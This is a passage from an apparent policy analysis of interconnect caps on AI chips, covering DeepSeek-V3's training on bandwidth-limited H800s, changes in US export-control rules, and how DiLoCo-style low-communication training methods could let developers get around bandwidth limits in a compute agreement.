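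Later software needs fewer multiprocessors for communication. According to NVIDIA's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel*, eight are enough to fill NVLink on chips of the H100's generation, and about four come close to the network adapters' maximum rate. A newer version of *DeepEP* is designed to use few or none. A large part of the 15% was therefore due to DeepSeek's first implementation and would not apply to someone who repeated the run today.

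Expert traffic is also a problem on chips with much faster links. The cloud company Nebius and the team behind PyTorch, a widely used AI programming framework, trained a model of V3's design on 256 of Nvidia's newer B200s. These chips have about 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth each way, more than four times the H800's. Replacing the standard communication software with DeepEP still increased training speed by 32%, from 651 to 859 tokens per second.

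### What the run cost and how fast the chips worked

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on the full cluster. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final training that turned it into an assistant took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.6 million, excluding all earlier research and test runs.

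DeepSeek's self-reported training figures are plausible and consistent with one another, although The Next Platform was "very skeptical" that so small a cluster could have trained the model from scratch. At 6 FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion parameters in use, the main run needed 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing by the 9.6 billion chip-seconds gives 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. This leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which is a noticeable share of the work in V3. Zhao and colleagues include it and report 385 trillion. These rates are 35% and 39% of the H800's theoretical BF16 peak of 989 trillion, and developers routinely achieve 35 to 40%.

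Meta's H100s each sustained about 400 trillion FLOP per second when training Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's H800s ran at 96% of that speed on the fuller count, or 86% on the simpler one.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | 16,384 H100s |
| NVLink, each way | 200 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| Network port per chip, each way | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion of 671 billion | all 405 billion |
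| Computation per token | 250 billion FLOP | 2,448 billion FLOP |
| Main number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Achieved per chip | 385 trillion FLOP/s | about 400 trillion FLOP/s |
| Share of BF16 peak | 39% | about 40% |

The close match is partly due to the number formats. Meta trained in BF16, while DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in FP8, which has twice the theoretical peak. DeepSeek achieved only 19% of that peak. The fair figure is between 19% and 39%, because V3 still did some operations in higher precision. So DeepSeek probably used its chips less efficiently than Meta, and FP8 made up most of the difference.

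It is hard to say how much of this inefficiency came from the interconnect. The chips lost up to 15% of their processing units to communication and about 10% of their time to idling. But FP8 also required extra work to apply the scales, and chips handle the experts' small matrix multiplications less efficiently than the larger ones in a dense model. Meta also had to coordinate eight times as many chips as DeepSeek. To isolate the effect of the NVLink cut, someone would have to train the same model with the same software on both chips.

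The comparison also shows why V3 was cheap to train. It needed about a tenth of the computation per token that Llama did, while the chips ran at roughly the same speed. The savings came mainly from the model's design, which also caused the heavy traffic between servers.

### Synchronization at every step

DeepSeek trained its two replicas of the model with ZeRO-1, a common form of data parallelism. Each chip stores the optimizer's data for only a share of the parameters, updates that share and sends the new values to the others. All the chips therefore began each step with the same version of the model. The run took about 240,000 steps over nearly two months, so the chips exchanged updates about every 20 seconds.

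These exchanges were a small part of the traffic. Each chip held roughly 3.4 billion parameters, including the second copy that DualPipe required. Even at the 6 bytes per parameter that Meta's method needed, the exchanges would come to about 20 GB per chip per step. The expert traffic came to as much as 306 GB per chip per step, an average of 15 GB/s (123 Gb/s) in each direction for the entire run.

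DiLoCo would have reduced only the 20 GB, because all of V3's expert traffic stayed inside the replicas. Instead of using DiLoCo, DeepSeek synchronized its whole cluster at every step, over a network that gave each chip an uncapped 400 Gb/s connection.

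## What the H800 case shows about chip-level caps

From October 2022 to November 2023, the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China partly by link speed, then dropped that criterion. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had made to stay under the link-speed limit. This is the closest there has been to a trial of an interconnect cap, although BIS, the agency that wrote the rule, did not design it as a trial.

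### The 600 GB/s threshold

Under the 2022 rule, a company needed a license to sell China any chip that reached two thresholds at once, and BIS would normally refuse. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processed. A chip working with 16-bit numbers reached that score at 300 trillion operations per second. The second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule, was an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 GB/s or more over all inputs and outputs except those to memory. Both directions counted, so 300 GB/s each way was enough.

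The link threshold was meant to separate two kinds of chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the White House wanted to restrict chips built to work together in data centers but not those that work singly, such as the ones in game consoles. BIS could choose a number that separated the two groups without working out how slow a link must be to make training impractical.

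The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by bringing a chip below either one. It reduced interconnect bandwidth and kept processing performance the same. The A100, whose NVLink ran at exactly 600 GB/s, became the A800 at 400 GB/s, and the H100 became the H800. CSIS's later review, *Where the Chips Fall*, gives 300 GB/s for the H800, but Zhao and colleagues, who trained on the chip, give 400 GB/s.

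Nvidia probably limited NVLink to 400 GB/s, rather than just under 600 GB/s, because the threshold applied to the combined bandwidth of all the chip's connections. An H100-type chip also has a link to the server's processor and network adapter that carries up to 128 GB/s, counting both directions. With NVLink at 400 GB/s, the total is about 528 GB/s. With NVLink at 500 GB/s, it would have been about 628 GB/s, which is over the 600 GB/s limit.

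The rule also had a lower tier, for which a chip had to meet only one of the two criteria. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor* gives the lower tier's thresholds as 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s. The H800 exceeded both, but BIS controlled this tier only for anti-terrorism reasons, and those controls did not stop ordinary sales to China.

BIS did not restrict the network between servers. When a company asked about routers and switches fast enough to meet the thresholds, BIS replied that it had not intended the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment.

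### Why BIS dropped the link criterion

The 2023 rule restricted chips based on either their arithmetic score alone or that score together with "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The table gives the thresholds for data-center chips.

| Rule | Arithmetic score | Performance density | Link speed, both directions | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
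| October 2022 | 4,800 or more | no criterion | 600 GB/s or more | License |
| October 2023 | 4,800 or more | any | no criterion | License |
| October 2023 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | no criterion | License |
| October 2023 | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | no criterion | Advance notice |
| October 2023 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | no criterion | Advance notice |

The H800's score is about 15,800 (989 trillion operations per second multiplied by 16 bits), more than three times the main threshold. Once link speed no longer counted, Nvidia needed a license to sell it.

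In the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it had learned that some other chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled. It added the density criterion to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" with the same combined power. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, states that the rule removes "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter. In a reply to public comments in the Federal Register, BIS says instead that it is keeping the parameter, but the new thresholds contain no link speed.

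BIS published no measurements to support "nearly comparable", so its judgment is weak evidence about the size of the H800's handicap. The judgment is at least independent of DeepSeek, because BIS reached it more than a year before V3 came out. The 2023 rule still separates gaming chips from the rest, as the link criterion did, but it now does so by exempting less powerful chips if they are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", regardless of their links.

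Another reason, according to CSIS, is that the criterion was easy to game. A manufacturer could understate a chip's link speed, or sell a chip with a "configurable" speed and let the buyer raise it later. The redesigns themselves annoyed Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. If a company built a chip around a threshold so that China could still use it for AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

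The H800 trained almost as well as the H100 at one particular interconnect speed, so a treaty could fix that problem by setting a lower limit. The problem of configurable speeds would remain at any limit that a chip's own settings enforce, which is a reason to prefer a physical barrier that inspectors can see.

### What later rules limit

Later restrictions focused more on memory. In December 2024, according to CSIS, the United States banned sales to China of most high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data. In April 2025, it began to require a license for Nvidia's H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made interconnect bandwidth a criterion again and added memory bandwidth as another.

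After the 2023 rule, Nvidia took the opposite approach with the H20. It restored full-speed links and reduced the chip's arithmetic speed. A chip of normal size avoids the advance-notice tier only if its score is below 2,400, which means less than 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H800 can do 6.6 times as many. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 chips at that limit, running at the same share of their peak speed as the H800s did, the main run would have taken almost a year instead of 54 days. Faster links might have raised that share somewhat, but they could not have increased it 6.6-fold.

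Huawei's chips are a poorer comparison because the main restrictions on them limit how many Huawei can make. *Silent Saboteurs*, an early-2025 review of US policy by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes Huawei's Ascend AI processors as wholly dependent on imported high-bandwidth memory. It also cites a press report that the share of usable chips on the Ascend production line had risen from 20% to 40% in a year. A developer who trains on these chips faces shortages that have little to do with interconnects.

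### How much slower the H800 is

The H800's slower NVLink should hurt most in a run that relies on tensor parallelism. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B used tensor parallelism in every server, so it is a good test case for estimating how much slower the same run would have been on H800s.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives about 118 GB of tensor-parallel traffic received by each of Meta's chips in a 6.2-second step. At about 80% of NVLink's advertised rate, which is what DeepSeek achieved, the traffic takes 0.33 seconds on an H100 and 0.74 seconds on an H800. If none of it overlaps with computation, the step takes 0.41 seconds longer on the H800, a slowdown of 7%.

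That estimate is probably too low, because the formula treats a layer as one pair of matrix multiplications. A real layer has an attention part and a second part that processes each token separately, and each part needs its own exchange. Counting both exchanges gives a slowdown of 13%, or about 12 extra days on a three-month run.

This figure is calculated rather than benchmarked, ignores latency and congestion, and covers only one way of dividing the work. Spreading tensor parallelism over more chips would increase the loss, and overlapping some of the traffic with computation would reduce it. But the calculation does describe a company that makes no attempt to adapt to the cap. The earlier estimate for V3 with tensor parallelism, 2.6 extra seconds in a 20-second step, also comes to 13%.

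### Did engineering defeat the cap?

According to one popular account of V3, the cap should have crippled DeepSeek, but brilliant engineering overcame it. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800" (quoted in Willison 2025). He thought that with H100s, the company would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimizations.

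This seems right about the decision to avoid tensor parallelism, but much less convincing about the rest. The overlapping schedule and the limit of four servers per token mainly dealt with traffic over the InfiniBand ports, and an H100 in a normal cluster has the same ports. FP8 arithmetic is just as useful on an H100, and a mixture-of-experts model saves computation on any chip. DeepSeek would have had good reasons to do most of this work even without the export rule.

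If a company that did nothing to work around the cap would have lost roughly a tenth of its speed, then engineering can have recovered only that tenth. The cap was mild, and coping with it took no great ingenuity. A developer could have bought more chips instead, since the rule did not restrict the number of H800s. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 13% more chip time for V3's main run would have cost about $0.7 million.

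This sum leaves out engineering time and the processing power the chips used to move data. The cap caused some of this overhead, though nobody outside the company can say how much. The overhead is also mostly one-time. DeepSeek released its communication software, so the next team to train on H800s could build on it. An agreement that relied on such overhead would weaken as engineers published their solutions.

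### Was the number of chips the real limit?

DeepSeek filled only an eighth of its network, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to policy and regulation. If it had kept V3's training efficiency, a full network could have finished the same run in about a week, or a run eight times as large (about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP) in the same 54 days. A 13% slowdown matters little compared with that eightfold difference.

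That explanation is vague because Zhao and colleagues do not say which policy they mean. The 2022 rule did not limit how many H800s a Chinese company could buy, so they most likely mean the 2023 rule, which ended normal sales. If so, the link criterion itself did not help keep the cluster small. DeepSeek may also have had other chips. Rhodium Group notes that estimates of its holdings vary widely and that some include H100s.

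Still, DeepSeek has consistently described the supply of chips as its problem. Rhodium Group reports that the company calls restricted access to chips a significant impediment, and argues that DeepSeek's efficiency does not remove the need for large amounts of computing power. Other developers can copy the same techniques and train bigger models on their bigger clusters. According to Rhodium, US officials expect the gap to grow as newer chips that China cannot buy come into use.

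I think the number of chips best explains what held DeepSeek back, but that conclusion is about export controls, which aim to keep chips out of a country. An agreement that leaves surplus chips in place doesn't limit their number. Its members would already have enough chips to fill such a network, possibly far more, so only the limits on interconnect would keep them from a large training run.

### From a halving to far tighter caps

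In the Llama estimate, a run that spends a fraction p of its time waiting for a link takes 1 + p(k − 1) times as long when a cap makes that link k times slower. For Llama on H100s, p is between 5% and 11%, so the H800's k of 2.25 adds 7% to 13% to the training time. Scher and Thiergart's example of a cap that works is one that slows training by a factor of 100. For this run, that would require a k between 900 and 1,900.

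Even a tighter NVLink cap would stop only developers who didn't adapt. DeepSeek responded to the slow NVLink by relying on links that the rule had left at full speed. Other developers evading a cap would presumably do the same, so a chip-level cap would have to slow the network ports as well as NVLink. A pod-level cap leaves no fast route out of the pod, so V3's training doesn't show whether such a cap would work.

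A chip-level cap this tight would also greatly slow inference. Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast V3 could generate text if each chip held one expert per layer and handled 32 tokens at a time. In each layer, sending the tokens to nine experts and returning the results takes 121 microseconds over a 50 GB/s port. V3 has 61 layers and two batches take turns, so each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds and a user gets at most 67 tokens per second. On Nvidia's newer racks, with 900 GB/s each way, the theoretical maximum is about 1,200 tokens per second.

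By the same calculation, if every link were held to 0.45 GB/s each way, a thousandth of NVLink's speed, V3 would produce about 0.6 tokens per second for each user, much slower than most people read. Spreading the model over fewer chips would reduce the traffic between them, but a model too large for one chip always needs some. A pod-level cap avoids this slowdown because the chips that run a model together keep their fast links.

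## Synchronizing rarely: DiLoCo and its successors

In ordinary data parallelism, replicas average their gradients after every step. Averaging less often would reduce the data they send, and local SGD is the simplest way to do that. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, takes many small steps, each guided by the gradient of one batch.) In local SGD, each replica takes several steps alone on its own data, then the replicas average their parameters and continue from the average. Researchers have rediscovered this idea several times since 1993, including for training small models across many phones.

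Sebastian Stich proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (2018) that the method works on convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the same minimum error. A language model's error is not convex, so the evidence for language models has to come from experiments. Most earlier experiments let replicas train alone for at most 20 steps, which would help little on a very slow link.

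### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, extends the interval to hundreds of steps. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, kept the structure of local SGD but used one optimizer inside each replica and a different one to combine the replicas. The procedure has six steps:

1. All replicas start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own data with AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer, and ends with its own parameters, θₘ.
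3. Each replica calculates its pseudo-gradient, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients to get Δ.
5. The outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ.
6. The replicas copy the new θ and begin the next round.

Inside a replica, the chips can use tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism as usual. The replicas need the slow link only when they combine their results.

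The outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total, v, of past updates. In each round it calculates

v ← μv + Δ, and then θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv),

where typical settings are μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and the average is 0.08. Local SGD would set the parameter to 0.92. In DiLoCo's first round v is 0.08, so the outer step is 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.11. The parameter moves to 0.89, which is further than either replica took it. If the average is 0.08 again in the next round, the step grows to about 0.15. Changes on which the replicas keep agreeing therefore build up, while changes on which they disagree cancel out. Douillard and colleagues also tried plain averaging and Adam as the outer optimizer, and both did worse.

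### How much traffic this saves

A pseudo-gradient has one number per parameter, like a gradient, so each exchange is as large as before. But exchanges happen only once every H steps, so average traffic falls by a factor of H.

With H = 500, each of Llama 3.1 405B's 128-chip pods would exchange its 810 GB every 52 minutes instead of every 6.2 seconds, cutting its average rate from 131 GB/s each way to 0.26 GB/s (2.1 Gb/s). If eight pods shared Llama's batch instead of 128, each would need about 130 Mb/s. Both rates are far above the 1 Mb/s in Scher and Thiergart's example. At 1 Mb/s, one exchange would take 75 days, while the computing between exchanges would take 52 minutes with 128 pods and 14 hours with eight.

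A pod now processes H times its share of the batch between exchanges. A developer can cut traffic by increasing either H or that share, so two experiments with the same H may need very different links.

### The first experiments

Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. One replica first trained normally for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas then each took 64,000 more steps, synchronizing every 500 steps, or 128 times in total. To make the test harder, the team sorted the text by topic so that each replica trained on different topics.

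They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better.

| Method | Computation | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism with 8× the batch | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with 8 replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica with 8× the steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

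DiLoCo did better than data parallelism that used the same computation and 500 times as much communication. But the comparison favored DiLoCo. Data parallelism had to use batches of about 4 million tokens, which is a lot for such a small model, and the last row suggests that much of the computation in those batches was wasted. The eight replicas also had plenty of time to converge, because they processed nearly 100 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

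In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) repeated the experiment at Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training, and released the code. Their eight replicas started from scratch and reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 13.68 for data parallelism. DiLoCo was clearly behind halfway through the 88,000 steps and caught up only at the end. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that four replicas would be better for a run of that length.

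Jaghouar and colleagues then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four replicas, with less success. Data parallelism reached a perplexity of 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 when it synchronized every 125 steps and 11.14 when it synchronized every 500. A single replica with a quarter of the computation reached 11.85, so DiLoCo synchronizing every 500 steps achieved only about half of data parallelism's improvement over a single replica. They suggest that the replicas synchronized too rarely for the amount of text, because this run used batches four times as large and half as many steps. DiLoCo was still catching up when the run ended.

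This experiment also tested real slow links. The replicas were servers with eight H100s each, in Canada, Finland and two US states, connected at 127 to 935 Mb/s. The servers computed for 67.5 minutes, then spent about five minutes exchanging pseudo-gradients at 2 bytes per number, so communication took 6.9% of the time. Averaged over the whole cycle, each server needed only about 6 Mb/s in each direction. A pod of 128 H100s would process the same text 16 times as fast, so it would need about 100 Mb/s.

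### Loss at larger sizes

These experiments left open whether the method gets better or worse as models grow. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, using nine model sizes and one to eight replicas. They trained nearly every size on 20 tokens of text per parameter and synchronized every 30 steps. For models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, they tuned the batch size and the learning rates (which set how far the optimizer moves the parameters in each step) separately for each method, so the comparison with data parallelism was fair. For the models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, they predicted these settings from the smaller models.

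The table gives their results as the change in loss compared with data parallelism. Loss measures the error on unseen text, and its exponential is perplexity.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
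| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

More replicas make the result worse at every size up to 2.4 billion parameters, but the penalty shrinks as the model grows. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale relative to data parallelism. This is clearly true up to 2.4 billion parameters, but with four replicas the penalty is the same at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion. The improvement may have stopped, or the predicted settings for the two largest models may have been slightly off.

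A small reduction in loss can take a lot of computation, because loss falls slowly as models grow. In the team's fit for data parallelism, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. Computation grows with N², because the amount of text grows along with the model. On that basis, DiLoCo's 1.1% penalty with eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters means it would need about 25% more computation to reach the same loss as data parallelism. At 35 million parameters, it would need 2.2 times as much computation as data parallelism. With four replicas at 10 billion parameters, it would need only about 6% more.

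DiLoCo's outer optimizer improves training even with a single replica, which has no other replicas to synchronize with. Part of DiLoCo's good performance therefore comes from a better optimizer, which a developer with fast links could also use. This makes a single DiLoCo replica a better baseline than data parallelism for estimating what a developer loses by splitting up the chips. Against that baseline, training a 2.4-billion-parameter model with eight replicas takes about 35% more computation.

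Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than data parallelism, so it can use more chips at once. The best learning rate for the outer optimizer depends on H and the number of replicas but hardly at all on model size. Someone planning a secret run could therefore find good settings using small models that an agreement allows.

### Average and peak bandwidth

The original DiLoCo reduces average traffic but not peak traffic. The link sits idle for hundreds of steps, then every replica must exchange the whole model at once and wait for the exchange to finish. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to spread out and reduce the traffic.

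First, they divide the model into fragments and synchronize one at a time. With H = 100 and two fragments, the replicas exchange the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. They still exchange each parameter once every 100 steps, so average traffic stays the same. The team used fragments of three layers, which cut the largest burst to one-eighth of its size for a 24-layer model.

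The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined version arrives a few steps later, each replica mixes it with its own version, which has changed in the meantime. In tests on a model of 500 million parameters, a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The team recommends a delay of no more than five steps, because simulations of a larger model showed little further gain in speed from longer delays.

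Finally, the replicas send each number in the pseudo-gradient as 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. One bit gives the sign and three give the size, rounded to a power of two. Each replica then uses full precision to add up the numbers it receives. The team found no loss of quality from this rounding.

The table shows how the changes combine for a model with 10 billion parameters, which fills 20 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. It lists the bandwidth a replica needs in each direction, assuming that a training step takes 5 seconds and that the replica sends and receives one copy of whatever it has to synchronize. The peak is the rate needed to finish an exchange within one step, or within five steps where communication overlaps with computing.

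| Method | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 32 Gb/s | 32 Gb/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 0.32 Gb/s | 32 Gb/s |
| With ten fragments | 0.32 Gb/s | 3.2 Gb/s |
| With overlap over five steps as well | 0.32 Gb/s | 0.64 Gb/s |
| With 4-bit numbers as well | 0.08 Gb/s | 0.16 Gb/s |

A pod-level cap limits the peak rate. A replica that sends everything in one burst leaves most of its allowance unused, then has to stop computing while the burst is sent. On a 0.32 Gb/s link, the original DiLoCo in this example would compute for 500 seconds and then wait for 500. A replica that sends fragments continuously could use the whole allowance and hardly wait. Streaming therefore helps an evader even when it doesn't reduce the total data sent.

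The team tested the full method with two replicas on a model of 1 billion parameters. After 250 billion tokens, the model's loss was 2.45, the same as with data parallelism. The replicas exchanged 11 TB over the whole run instead of 4,418 TB, a 400-fold reduction. Synchronizing only every H steps accounts for a factor of 100, and the smaller numbers account for a factor of 4. The team calculates that the run would take 8.75 hours on a 1 Gb/s link and 6.75 hours on an infinitely fast link. Data parallelism would take 1,097 hours on the same 1 Gb/s link.

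These results are for two replicas, the easiest case. With H = 100, the method did slightly worse than data parallelism on the smallest models but caught up on larger ones.

For much larger models, the bandwidth figures come from simulations. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues estimate that to keep chips computing 95% of the time, Streaming DiLoCo needs 1 to 5 Gb/s and data parallelism needs 100 to 300 Gb/s, whether the model has 1 billion or 100 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues simulated training Llama 3.1 405B using the original DiLoCo with H = 300, and found that it needed 0.7 Gb/s to keep chips computing half the time, compared with 127 Gb/s for data parallelism. These simulations estimate only training speed and do not test the quality of the resulting models.

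### Replicas that do not wait for each other

In Streaming DiLoCo the replicas still train in step, so if one fails or slows down, the others have to wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush et al., 2026) removes this dependence. The method is mainly meant to keep very large clusters running when chips fail, but it would also suit a developer with scattered and unreliable pods.

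Each replica trains at its own pace and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer. When a fragment is due, the syncer collects it from the replicas that are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time to spare, and leaves out the rest. It gives more weight to replicas that have processed more text since their last update. It then applies the outer optimizer and sends the updated fragment to all replicas. A replica that was briefly offline receives the updates it missed, and one that was offline for longer copies the current state from another replica.

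The syncer runs on ordinary processors, not AI chips, and the replicas need to contact one another only when one has to recover. An inspector who looked only for connections between pods of AI chips could therefore miss the exchange, because each pod would appear to be communicating with a normal server.

Decoupled DiLoCo used 24 fragments and H = 24, so the replicas exchange one fragment at every step and traffic is nearly constant. To make the fragments similar in size, the software sorts the model's matrices from largest to smallest and adds each to the fragment that is smallest at that point. Peak traffic is then close to the average, but the average is higher than in earlier versions, which used longer intervals. For the example 10-billion-parameter model, this design would need a steady 1.3 Gb/s with 2-byte numbers or 0.33 Gb/s with 4-bit numbers.

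The team ran its own simulation of training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers with 5-second steps. In the simulation, keeping the chips computing 90% of the time takes 37 Gb/s of bandwidth with data parallelism, 0.59 Gb/s with Decoupled DiLoCo, and 0.15 Gb/s with the 4-bit version.

They also trained models with eight replicas and compared them with data parallelism on standard benchmarks for text and for images.

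| Parameters | Text, data parallelism | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, data parallelism | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 52.3 | 51.6 | 44.1 | 43.3 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Decoupled DiLoCo seems to match data parallelism on text, but it scored lower on images at all three model sizes. The team nevertheless describes the two methods as equally good. The gap may close with longer training. When the team trained the 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens instead of 72 billion, the image scores were 58.7 for data parallelism and 58.8 for Decoupled DiLoCo. Mixture-of-experts models also gave similar results with both methods, although each replica could balance the load on its experts only locally.

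The team notes, however, that Acker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, found that their version of DiLoCo performed worse than data parallelism and that further training did not fix the problem.

The team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas spread across four regions of the United States, using only the minimum bandwidth available by default. Training was about as fast as with all eight replicas in one data center. Data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls the comparison with data parallelism somewhat contrived, since nobody would plan a large data-parallel run without reserving bandwidth for it.

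Replicas can also join for only part of a run. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent replicas and simulated a daily cycle in which up to 12 more joined when chips were free. With all 12, the run finished in 62% of the normal time, and the loss was 0.23% higher. Under an agreement that leaves chips in use for inference, an evader could similarly add pods that serve users during the day and are mostly idle at night.

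### Longer intervals

The longer the replicas train alone, the further they drift apart, and the less useful their average becomes. In the 2023 experiments, Douillard, Feng and colleagues tried values of H from 50 to 2,000. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication by a factor of 20 and increased perplexity by 2.9%, which corresponds to an increase of about 1% in loss. Charles and colleagues tested values up to 300 and also found that loss rises with H, except that synchronizing at every step gave the highest loss. The increase was smaller for larger models, which suggests that replicas of large models could train alone for longer.

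OpenDiLoCo reports a higher penalty at 1.1 billion parameters than at 150 million, which seems to contradict this. But the larger model was trained with fewer replicas, larger batches and a much shorter run relative to its size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The next table converts perplexities to loss so that several of the experiments can be compared on a common scale.

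| Experiment | Parameters | Replicas | H | Loss compared with data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard, Feng and colleagues | 150 million | 8 | 500 | −0.7% |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 150 million | 8 | 500 | +0.1% |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 1.1 billion | 4 | 125 | +1.0% |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 1.1 billion | 4 | 500 | +2.4% |
| Douillard, Donchev and colleagues | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | 0% |
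| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | 30 | +1.1% |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | +0.3% |

None of these experiments combines a large model, many replicas and a long interval between synchronizations, and an evader would need all three under a tight cap. The good results at 10 billion parameters come from an interval of only 30 steps, and the 500-fold cut in communication worked well only for a model with 150 million parameters. The largest direct comparison with data parallelism in the Decoupled DiLoCo paper, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Other groups have trained larger models over slow links, but did not train the same models with data parallelism for comparison.

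Shrinking the messages further would also save bandwidth, but simple rounding soon reaches its limit. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that going from 16 bits per number to 4 raised loss by 0.09%. At 2 bits loss rose by 32% and at 1 bit by 83%, which made the models useless. Methods that choose more carefully what to leave out can shrink the messages more.

### More replicas

Adding replicas helps less and less. In the 2023 experiments, going from one replica to eight reduced perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02. Going from eight to 64 took eight times as much computation but reduced perplexity only to 14.96.

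One reason is that the replicas' pseudo-gradients are almost at right angles to one another, as Decoupled DiLoCo found. If M pseudo-gradients of length R are all at right angles, their average has a length of only R/√M, so with 16 replicas the combined update is a quarter as long as each replica's own. Decoupled DiLoCo corrects for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. With 16 replicas, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and its image score from 28.2 to 33.6. But eight replicas scored 37.6 on images with the same method, so the correction recovered only part of the loss.

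To estimate what happens with many more replicas, one has to extrapolate. Charles and colleagues fitted the formula

L ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. To keep the loss constant as M increases, N has to grow in proportion to M^0.118 and computation in proportion to M^0.236. Compared with a single replica, eight would need about 1.6 times the computation and 10,000 about nine times. Epoch AI's reading of the same scaling laws is slightly more favorable, at 1.5 times for eight replicas and about six times for 10,000.

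The figure for eight replicas is based on measurements, but it is probably too high for large models. The formula assumes the same percentage penalty at every model size, while the measured penalty fell from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. The figure for 10,000 replicas is much more speculative, because it extends a curve more than a thousandfold beyond its last data point. Charles and colleagues also tried a formula in which the penalty grows exponentially with the number of replicas. It predicted the results for the 2.4-billion-parameter model better, but at 10,000 replicas it would give an absurdly large penalty. The data are not enough to tell which formula is closer to the truth, but if the sixfold estimate is roughly right, a country with enough surplus chips could accept the waste.

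Adding replicas also increases the bandwidth each pod needs. In another of the team's fits, the best total batch size grows in proportion to M^0.34. With eight times as many replicas, the batch only doubles, so each replica gets about a quarter as much text per step. It finishes its H steps four times as fast and therefore needs four times the bandwidth, unless H increases.

### The whole model in every pod

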